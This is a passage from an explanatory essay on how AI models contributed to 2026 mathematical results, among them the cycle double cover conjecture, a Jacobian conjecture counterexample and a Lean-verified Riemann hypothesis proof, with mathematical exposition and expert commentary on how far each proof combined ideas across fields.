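A process for which $h(n)$ is close to $1/(n\log n)$ for every large $n$ would therefore prove the conjecture.

Earlier work had in effect always used the same process. Going down from a number, it divides by the largest prime factor each time, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. Going up from 1, the corresponding random chain passes through $n$ with probability

$$\frac1n\prod_{p<P(n)}\left(1-\frac1p\right)\approx\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{n\log P(n)},$$

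where the product runs over primes, $P(n)$ is the largest prime factor of $n$, and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. Since $P(n)$ is at most $n$, this gives a limit of $e^{\gamma}\approx1.78$ on the score. Lichtman needed further arguments to reach 1.399. The chains alone can't give anything better than 1.78, because some sets that aren't primitive also meet each of these chains at most once, and their scores do come close to 1.78.

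GPT-5.4 Pro used the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda$ instead. If $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, then $\Lambda(q)=\log p$, and otherwise $\Lambda(q)=0$. Number theorists have long used it to study how the primes are distributed, and its basic property is that

$$\sum_{q\mid n}\Lambda(q)=\log n.$$

For $n=12$, the prime-power divisors are 2, 4 and 3, and their $\Lambda$ values add up to $\log2+\log2+\log3=\log12$. Dividing each value by $\log n$ gives numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The new process moves from $n$ to $n/q$ with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$.

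| Step down from 12 | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 3, leaving 4 | 100% | 44% |
| Divide by 2, leaving 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Divide by 4, leaving 3 | 0% | 28% |

The old process increasingly favours numbers whose largest prime factor is small, and the new one doesn't. With the right probabilities for going up from 1, the new chain passes through each $n>1$ with probability exactly

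$$h(n)=\int_1^\infty\frac{\log n}{\zeta(s)\,n^s}\,ds,$$

where $\zeta(s)=1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\cdots$. When $n$ is large, only values of $s$ near 1 matter. There $1/\zeta(s)$ is about $s-1$, and the integral comes to about $1/(n\log n)$. That proves the conjecture.

People supplied much of this tidy version. Terence Tao's *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026) credits the AI-assisted proofs with the switch to $\Lambda$, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that specialists had begun by translating the problem into probability, whereas the model kept the original language and linked it to probability only implicitly. Tao conjectured that the new process had an exact formula like the one above, George Lowther proved that one existed, and Will Sawin and Barreto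 each worked it out. Lichtman told Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the model's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant.

Tao said that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had tried because it looked wrong to humans. Physics World quotes him calling it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Daniel Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", a description he would not give to earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

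Specialists disagree less about the mathematics than about how distant the formula was from the problem. I would count the proof as cross-field transfer over a very short distance, since Scientific American describes the formula as well known in related parts of mathematics. The proof could also be called recombination within number theory, because everyone who works on primitive sets knows the von Mangoldt function. But recombination, as defined earlier, uses methods that specialists already apply to the problem, and nobody had applied this one. Lichtman had spent years on primitive sets and had got stuck on this question, whereas Carl Pomerance could quickly adapt his own argument to get a result similar to the proof of Problem 728.

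The method also worked on other problems. A similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved another conjecture from 1966, Problem 1217, about long divisibility chains. People and models together used the method to prove a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, and to shorten Lichtman's proof that the primes have the highest score.

Tao thinks the work may lead to a new theory, which he calls the "developmental anatomy of integers". In this theory, a number gains or loses prime factors over time, and a primitive set is a stage that each number passes through at most once. Alexeev and colleagues describe a continuous random process of this kind, the "zeta process", which they say was implicit in several other proofs that GPT-5.4 generated. The zeta process comes closer to a new concept than anything in the unit distance proof, but people, not the model, recognised and named it.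 Tao told Scientific American that the result's long-term significance was still uncertain.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved one of the central conjectures of graph theory. A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A cycle is a loop of edges that passes through each of its vertices only once. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the graph, so it can't belong to any cycle. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice.

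The six edges of a tetrahedron are an easy example, because each edge borders two of the four triangular faces. The same idea works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing, since each edge then has a region on either side. The difficult cases are graphs that can't be drawn this way. Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem is at least 80 years old, although most news reports called the conjecture 50 years old.

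*A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) presents a slightly modified proof that an advanced undergraduate could follow. It starts with the well-known result that the conjecture holds in general if it holds for every graph that has exactly three edges at each vertex and stays connected when any two edges are removed.

The next step uses a theorem that François Jaeger and Peter Kilpatrick proved independently in the 1970s. It lets one label each edge with three binary digits, never 000, so that the labels at every vertex cancel, meaning that each of the three positions contains an even number of 1s. For example, 001, 010 and 011 cancel.

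The proof then replaces each label with a pair of strings. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the labels at some vertex, and choose any string $t$ for that vertex. Strings are added digit by digit, with $1+1=0$. The three edges get these pairs:

$$\{t+b,\;t+c\},\qquad \{t+a,\;t+c\},\qquad \{t+a,\;t+b\}.$$

With the labels 001, 010 and 011 and $t=000$, the pairs are {010, 011}, {001, 011} and {001, 010}. Each string at the vertex appears in exactly two pairs. For any given string, every vertex in the graph therefore has either zero or two edges whose pairs contain that string, so these edges form separate cycles. Together, the cycles for all eight strings use every edge twice, once for each string in its pair.

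But an edge has two ends, and both vertices must give it the same pair. This requirement gives a system of linear equations for the strings $t$. As *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) explains, such a system has a solution unless some of the equations add up to $0=1$. Suppose some combination of the equations makes all the unknowns cancel. Each vertex then contributes 1 to what remains if an odd number of its edges are involved in the combination, and 0 if an even number are. Adding up these contributions counts every such edge twice, once at each end, so the total is 0. The equations therefore never add up to $0=1$, and suitable strings always exist.

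Oum traces the reduction and the labels to earlier graph theorists, and the test for whether the equations have a solution is standard linear algebra. He cites no earlier source for the use of pairs or for the final count. Graph theorists had used the same labels on closely related questions for half a century, and the proof needed nothing from outside the subject, so it recombined ideas within a field. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* likewise reports that the proof combined methods people had tried before and "managed to squeeze a bit more out of them".

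Noga Alon commented that "surprisingly, the proof is short". Andrew Sutherland of MIT suspects that a problem's reputation can make it harder to solve, because students and experts avoid it, and he expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. OpenAI's prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before considering stopping. Sutherland describes most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort.

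The result is therefore strong evidence against Cole Wyeth's view of models, but it does little to answer Dwarkesh Patel's question. The method has limits even within graph theory. It produces up to eight collections of cycles, one for each string. Five are conjectured to always be enough, but Oum notes that this is still unproven.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The next major result was a formula that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had stated in 1939. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the formula on X on 19 July 2026 with no accompanying argument. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. For example, the map that takes $(x,y)$ to $(x,\,y+x^2)$ has an obvious inverse, which subtracts $x^2$ from the second coordinate.

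The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it isn't zero at some point, the map keeps nearby points separate there and one can undo it locally. Keller's conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, as it is in the example, then a polynomial map can undo the original everywhere at once. Alpöge's map takes $(x,y,z)$ to the point with coordinates

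$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is always $-2$. But the map sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so it has no inverse. Checking this takes a few minutes of algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions and remains open in two.

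Alpöge credited Claude Fable 5 with the formula for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and thanked Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem. He published the formula without the prompt or the model's output. In Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the mathematician Melissa Lee contrasts the result with the unit distance disproof and the solution to Problem 1196, which combined ideas from different areas. She thinks the difficulty here was navigating an enormous space of possible maps.

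A blind search would almost certainly have failed, as Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). For a general map made of polynomials of degree seven, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish, while each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust. This doesn't rule out a more intelligent search that used the formula's symmetry, in which replacing $x$, $y$ and $z$ with $tx$, $y/t$ and $z/t^2$ multiplies the three outputs by $1/t^2$, $1/t$ and $t$. Assuming this symmetry from the start leaves only 26 coefficients to choose in total and 36 equations to satisfy. There are still more equations than unknowns, but a computer could explore the possibilities. It is unknown whether Fable did anything like this.

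Mathematicians soon explained why the formula works. In Tao's account, the underlying map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The map sends three different pairs to the cubic $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. A slight change to a cubic moves its roots only slightly, so if the two polynomials in a pair have no root in common, one can still tell which root came from the linear one. Once one fixes how the two polynomials are scaled, the map is therefore reversible near every such pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

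A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, and Tao imposes two conditions to reduce the five dimensions to three. With the right conditions, the resulting space is ordinary three-dimensional space in unfamiliar coordinates. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Within four days, David Speyer found another description of the map, in which it sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extends Speyer's idea to every higher dimension, with maps that send as many points as one likes to the same place.

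Mathematicians worked out these explanations afterwards, so they don't show how the model found the formula. But they all use ideas from algebra and algebraic geometry, the conjecture's own field, and a search would have used the same kind of algebra. So the result most likely recombines ideas from within one field, though confirming that would require Fable's working.

Specialists also disagreed about how important the counterexample was. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role so far, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia replied, in effect, that a proof of the conjecture would have been a much bigger deal, and that the counterexample mostly shows there are a lot of polynomials. He compared it to a tablet from heaven on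 which is written only that cancer can be cured. Mathew, who had suggested the problem, also wanted an explanation, saying "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao, Speyer and Gao have since supplied much of that explanation, which weakens Blumberg's objection to the result itself but not his objection that it arrived without one.

### Navier–Stokes and the six-dimensional sphere

In the second half of 2026, models also answered two other famous questions. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch for Quanta Magazine, that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A long programme of human research made this possible, and people disputed who deserved the credit.

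Kakaes also describes how Alpöge used Claude to find a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a consistent way to describe its points with complex numbers. Mathematicians had looked for one since 1947, and an influential 1996 paper had wrongly claimed that none could exist. The write-up was nearly 100 pages, and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check." Boris Alexeev at OpenAI has since produced a formal proof of a version of the statement, but Abouzaid says mathematicians have only begun to understand the original argument and how it relates to the formal one.

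| Problem | What the model found | Fields combined | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations | A singularity | Not yet explained | Kakaes |
| Six-dimensional sphere | A complex structure | Not yet explained | Kakaes |

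## What did the proofs about the Riemann zeta function combine?

Between August and November 2026, models helped to produce three results about the Riemann zeta function. First, an Anthropic model showed that at least two thirds of the function's zeros lie where Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all of them do. In October, an OpenAI model proved that the rest don't extend all the way to the edge of the region that might contain them. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved Riemann's suggestion in full. Experts can explain how the October proof used older ideas, but they have only begun to understand the November one.

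### The zeta function and its zeros

The zeta function starts as an infinite sum, which Euler showed is also a product over the primes:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac1{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The sum and the product are equal because each whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes. In the product, the prime 2 contributes $1+1/2^s+1/4^s+\cdots$ and the prime 3 contributes $1+1/3^s+1/9^s+\cdots$. Multiplying these two sums gives one term for each number built from 2s and 3s. Facts about $\zeta$ therefore translate into facts about primes.

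The sum has a finite value only when $s$ is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, but these zeros are of little use for studying primes. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and they are symmetric about the critical line, where the real part is $\tfrac12$. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros lie on the critical line.

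Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the number of primes up to $x$. If a zero has real part $\beta$, its ripple grows roughly like $x^\beta$, so if the hypothesis is true, every ripple grows roughly like $\sqrt x$. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard smooth estimate is too high by only 38,263. A zero with real part 0.9 would eventually make this estimate far worse.

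### Two thirds of the zeros

Unable to prove the full hypothesis, mathematicians tried to prove that a good share of the zeros are on the line. Because there are infinitely many zeros, this share is the proportion among zeros up to some height, as the height increases. The best proven share was 41.6% until August 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

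Claude combined two lines of research. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how zeros are spaced. These techniques required assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so they could not be used to count the zeros that satisfy it. Farzad Aryan, and then Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh, made them work without that assumption. The second line was a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri on a quadratic form that André Weil had introduced.

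Weil's form takes a test function and returns a number, to which every zero contributes. Let $a$ be the value of the test function's transform at some zero, and $b$ its value at the zero's mirror image across the critical line. A zero on the line is its own mirror image, so $a=b$ and the zero contributes $|a|^2$, which is never negative. A pair of zeros off the line contributes

$$a\bar b+\bar a b=\tfrac12|a+b|^2-\tfrac12|a-b|^2,$$

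which is one positive square and one negative one. Counting the positive and negative squares is therefore a way to count zeros on and off the line. Weil's formula also expresses the same form in terms of primes, which lets mathematicians calculate with it before they know where the zeros are.

Claude did the counting with an inequality that uses only two averages. The simplest inequality of this type concerns a form's eigenvalues, which are the coefficients when it is written as a combination of independent squares. If the eigenvalues add up to $S>0$ and their squares add up to $Q$, then at least $S^2/Q$ of them are positive. For example, if $S=10$ and $Q=12.5$, at least eight are positive. The sum of squares involves pairs of zeros, and Montgomery's techniques estimate such sums well. Anthropic considers the bold step to be treating all the zeros together, on and off the line, even though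 their contributions overlap.

Claude found this result after Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, told it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it directed about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Sumner's other messages were mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

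After finding the bound, Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published it. It also had subagents look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and Claude worked with another employee to translate it into Lean.

Since Sumner contributed no mathematics, the connecting idea must have come from the model. But the model combined work within one field, since all the papers it drew on were about the zeta function's zeros. *On the Imaginary Part of $\zeta'/\zeta$* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that had already used Montgomery's approach to study what proportion of zeros are on the line. It also cites papers by Furman and by Youness Lamzouri on the two-thirds result, which both appeared within weeks.

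The number theorist James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that "there is no pathway" from such approaches to a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would allow exceptions, as long as they became vanishingly rare among the infinitely many zeros.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

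The October result covers every zero, but it confines them to a strip instead of a line. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) defines the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as the claim that, for some number $c$ below 1, no zero has a real part greater than $c$. Mathematicians had known since the 1890s that no zero has real part exactly 1. They could also exclude a region next to that edge, but the region became thinner and thinner with height, so no single $c$ worked for every zero.

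On 6 October OpenAI published a proof with $c=\tfrac78$ as one of 377 results from an internal model. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) states the theorem exactly. The theorem covers $\zeta$ and all Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of $\zeta$ whose coefficients repeat in a fixed pattern, as in $1-1/3^s+1/5^s-1/7^s+\cdots$. It also covers similar functions for the number system that contains $\sqrt{-3}$. By symmetry, the zeros of $\zeta$ must have real parts between $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac78$.

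For primes up to $10^{100}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this limits the error in the standard estimate to about $10^{87.5}$, out of roughly $4\times10^{97}$ primes. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to about $10^{50}$. But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Many arguments require the error to be smaller by some fixed power of $x$, and the exact power matters less.

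OpenAI also published a simpler proof with $c=\tfrac{11}{12}$. *Модель OpenAI нашла лазейку в гипотезе Римана, которую математики упускали годами* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the first version was 199 pages long and the second 49, so mathematicians concentrated on the second. Several of them independently reconstructed the main argument, in accounts ranging from half a page to 13 pages.

#### How the proof works

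The argument concerns the reciprocal of the zeta function,

$$\frac1{\zeta(s)}=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\mu(n)}{n^s}.$$

Here $\mu(n)$ is 0 if the square of a prime divides $n$. Otherwise it is $1$ when $n$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ when it has an odd number. Wherever $\zeta$ is zero, $1/\zeta$ is infinite. If the sum of $\mu(n)$ up to $X$ never grows faster than $X^c$, then $1/\zeta$ stays finite everywhere to the right of $c$, so $\zeta$ has no zeros there. If the signs were random, they would cancel enough to give this bound for any $c$ above $\tfrac12$. Before October, nobody could prove it for any $c$ below 1.

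OpenAI's model found that cancellation with the help of cubic Gauss sums, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. For a prime $p$ that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, the simplest version is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{2\pi i n^3/p}.$$

With $p=7$, the cubes of 0 to 6 leave remainders 0, 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6, so the sum is $1+6\cos(2\pi/7)\approx4.74$. Such a sum always lies between $-2\sqrt p$ and $2\sqrt p$, but its place in that range follows no simple rule. Samuel Patterson conjectured in 1978 that the sums have a slight positive bias and that, once they are scaled to a common range, their total over primes up to $N$ grows about as fast as $N^{5/6}$.

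Quanta Magazine (2022) describes how Roger Heath-Brown proved that the total can't be much larger than this. He used a cubic large sieve, an inequality that limits how strongly one list of numbers can match many patterns at once, and he thought it could be improved. Alexander Dunn and Radziwiłł later showed that it couldn't, and in 2021 they proved Patterson's conjecture assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions and their relatives.

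Much of what mathematicians know about these sums comes from metaplectic forms. An ordinary modular form is a function with so many symmetries that a small amount of information determines it. The symmetries of a metaplectic form have a twist, like that of $\sqrt z$, which changes sign when $z$ goes once around zero and returns to its original value after a second trip. Tomio Kubota constructed a cubic version, which takes three trips to return to its original value, and Patterson calculated the strength of each wave that makes up the function. Those strengths contain cubic Gauss sums, so the function's symmetries control how the sums add up. Antipov reports that metaplectic forms and a formula from 2021 were key to OpenAI's proof, and Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied partly on techniques Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered.

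A classical identity suggests why Gauss sums should have anything to do with $\mu$. Add a complex cube root of 1 to the integers, and let $g(c)$ be the cubic Gauss sum for an integer $c$ of this larger system. If $c$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, then

$$g(c)^3=\mu(c)\,c^2\,\bar c,$$

where $\mu$ is now the version for the larger system. That system has its own zeta function, which equals $\zeta$ times a Dirichlet L-function, so every zero of $\zeta$ is also a zero of the larger function.

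The final step is a proof by contradiction, which *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out for a slightly stronger version of the theorem:

1. Consider the whole family of L-functions at once, and let $\beta_*$ be the upper limit of the real parts of all their zeros. Suppose that $\beta_*$ is greater than the bound one wants to prove.
2. Construct a long sum and estimate it in two ways. One estimate shows directly that the sum is small.
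3. The other estimate shows that the sum is close to an integral containing the reciprocal of an L-function from the family. The integral must therefore be small too.
4. Because it is small, the reciprocal stays finite even slightly to the left of $\beta_*$. This is true for every function in the family.
5. But by the definition of $\beta_*$, some function in the family has a zero beyond that point, and its reciprocal blows up there. So $\beta_*$ can't exceed the bound.

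The accuracy of the estimate in step 3 depends on $\beta_*$, which covers every function in the family, so the choice of family matters. Antipov credits the model with finding a family to which existing results applied, which required a combination that researchers had avoided. A bound proved this way also improves the estimates that went into it, so mathematicians can repeat the argument to get a better bound. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) does this, starting from $\tfrac78$. The gains are small, and the bound in *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is still above 0.87.

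*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gives a shorter version that uses fourth powers instead of cubes. It estimates a sum of length $X$ whose generating function contains the reciprocal of a zeta function. The largest of its three errors is at most about $X^{-1/600}$ relative to the main term, so the sum is at most about $X^{599/600}$, and no zero has a real part above $\tfrac{599}{600}$. This bound is much weaker than OpenAI's, but any bound below 1 is enough to prove the quasi Riemann hypothesis. A person supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the person improved it.

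#### A surprising synthesis

Quanta Magazine reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to require them. It quotes Dunn, who teaches at Georgia Tech, calling the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis to study Gauss sums, and the model used tools from that work in its proof about zeros. "Seeing our tools used in OpenAI's proof was unexpected," he said in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*.

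The proof transfers knowledge between fields, though both are parts of number theory. Metaplectic forms are further from the usual study of zeta zeros than the von Mangoldt function is from primitive sets, and the zeta problem is far more important than Problem 1196. The proof also had consequences beyond $\zeta$. OpenAI's related work on another number theory conjecture led to *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026), which gives a bound of $1-\tfrac1{6000}$ for the zeta function of every number field. The AI system AxiomProver generated that proof and verified it in Lean. The hardest part was formalizing Kazhdan and Patterson's theory of metaplectic forms.

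This result is probably the model's clearest evidence so far that the answer to Patel's question is yes. The theorem is important, specialists have followed the argument, and the people whose tools it used had not seen the connection. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 results came from a single prompt. If this one did too, people had little opportunity to suggest the connection.

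But Antipov reports that specialists saw no clear way to extend the method from $\tfrac78$ to the critical line at $\tfrac12$, and Dunn thought it was too early to say whether the method would help. The full proof appeared about six weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He had also generated a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but he considered it too unreadable to publish.

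#### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

According to Alpöge, the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The analogue, which Weil had already proved by other means, limits how many solutions certain equations can have in a finite field. Stepanov constructed a function that vanishes several times at every solution. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at each solution, for example, there can be at most 100 solutions. Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture uses a related argument, in which the polynomial needs to vanish only once at each point.

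For a polynomial to vanish ten times at a point, it and its first nine derivatives must all be zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear how to carry Stepanov's argument over to the original hypothesis. In a simplified setting, Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas, one of which was itself new. He then guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for primes, which led them to theta lifts. A theta lift converts an automorphic form, a broad generalization of a modular form, into an automorphic form with a different group of symmetries. In a long chain of lifts, each lift could take the place of one more order of vanishing.

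For a sum over primes and their powers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt X$ lifts. Alpöge gives this suggestion as his one example of what would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of others. He had little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms the proof needed, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also credits an argument from OpenAI's published results that he recognised as Stepanov's method without the repeated vanishing.

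Alpöge therefore supplied the analogy with Stepanov and chose the setting, and Claude figured out how to make the analogy work. This division is approximate, because Claude compiled the timeline of their work afterwards and Alpöge warns that his descriptions of the parts he understands least may be wrong. If the division is roughly right, a person supplied a large part of the connecting idea. In that case, the proof of the full hypothesis is weaker evidence than the October proof that models notice connections for themselves, even though it settles a much greater problem.

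Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage, a number theorist, rejects this in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), arguing that a proof once needed an author who understood it but no longer does. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library, then agreed with a reader that this gave him too little credit. Persiflage concludes that the work on RH can now begin.

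#### What people have checked and understood

The proof is correct. The maintainers of Lean's main library of formal mathematics certified it one day after the release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Sutherland found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

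Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof by more than 99%, to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version proves the same five theorems and passed all his checks.

Mathematicians understand the end of the argument better than the beginning. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that it studies sums such as

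$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac yn-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)y,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the von Mangoldt function and $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, both familiar from Problem 1196. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then $G(y)-\log 2\pi$ never strays further from zero than about $0.046\sqrt y$. A zero whose real part $\beta$ is greater than $\tfrac12$ would make $G(y)$ swing up and down by an amount that grows like $y^\beta$.

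Because the swings go in both directions, an upper bound is enough to rule out such a zero. The proof establishes a bound only slightly weaker than $\sqrt y$ for certain weighted combinations of these sums. It holds for all $y$ from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$. A zero to the right of the critical line would again produce a point where a related function becomes unbounded, which the bound excludes. Symmetry then excludes zeros to the left.

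It is much harder to explain why the bound holds. The proof uses the chains of theta lifts, Galois representations (which describe the symmetries of polynomial equations by matrices) and methods from Iwasawa theory, which studies infinite towers of number fields. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use "the full power" of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large set of links between number theory and automorphic forms. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

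Attempts to write a readable version have so far stopped at this bound. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft that he wrote with three AI systems, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis but leaves out the crucial arithmetic estimate. The Lean code contains the missing proofs, so the gaps are in people's understanding. Many mathematicians want to understand the proof. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December, where Thorne, a number theorist, spoke about it.

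### Measuring the breadth of an unread proof

A Lean proof records which earlier results each step uses, so a program can map the subjects the proof draws on before anyone understands the argument. The neuroscientist Tony Zador mapped five proofs this way, with Claude's help, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Two came from AI: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The other three were human proofs that people had translated into Lean: Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture about sums of sets.

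Zador's first measure is the effective number of fields. It equals 1 if all the steps are in one field and $N$ if they are spread evenly over $N$ fields, and uneven spreads give something in between. A standard formula with these properties is $1/\sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of steps in field $i$. His other measure is the share of links that cross fields, where a link means that one step uses another. Here is how they would work for some imaginary proofs of ten steps, in which each step after the first uses only the one before it:

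| Steps of the proof | Effective fields | Links that cross fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in algebra | 1 | 0 of 9 |
| Eight in algebra, one in geometry, one in analysis | 1.5 | 2 of 9 |
| Five in algebra, then five in geometry | 2 | 1 of 9 |
| Alternating between algebra and geometry | 2 | 9 of 9 |

The last two proofs cover the same fields equally, but only the alternating one switches between them repeatedly. A high share of crossings between fields doesn't make a proof a better synthesis, since Dvir's proof needed only one good idea from another field.

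The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranked highest of the five on both measures, with 12 fields and 29% of links crossing between them. Zador concludes that the map largely supports what mathematicians had told him, that AI proofs draw on more areas of mathematics than human ones. But five proofs are too few to show whether their breadth comes from the AI or from the problems. A human proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably also have needed many fields.

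The field labels are also rough. Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, defined 35 fields by automatically clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers. Software then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results inside. For Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, only the file names were available. A separate project, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, labelled the files by the formal terms they use, and its labels agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time.

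Random mistakes of this kind make a proof look broader than it is. Suppose a proof lies entirely in one field, but the software assigns one file in ten to some other field at random. Both files in a link would be labeled correctly only about 81% of the time, so the other 19% of links would wrongly appear to cross fields.

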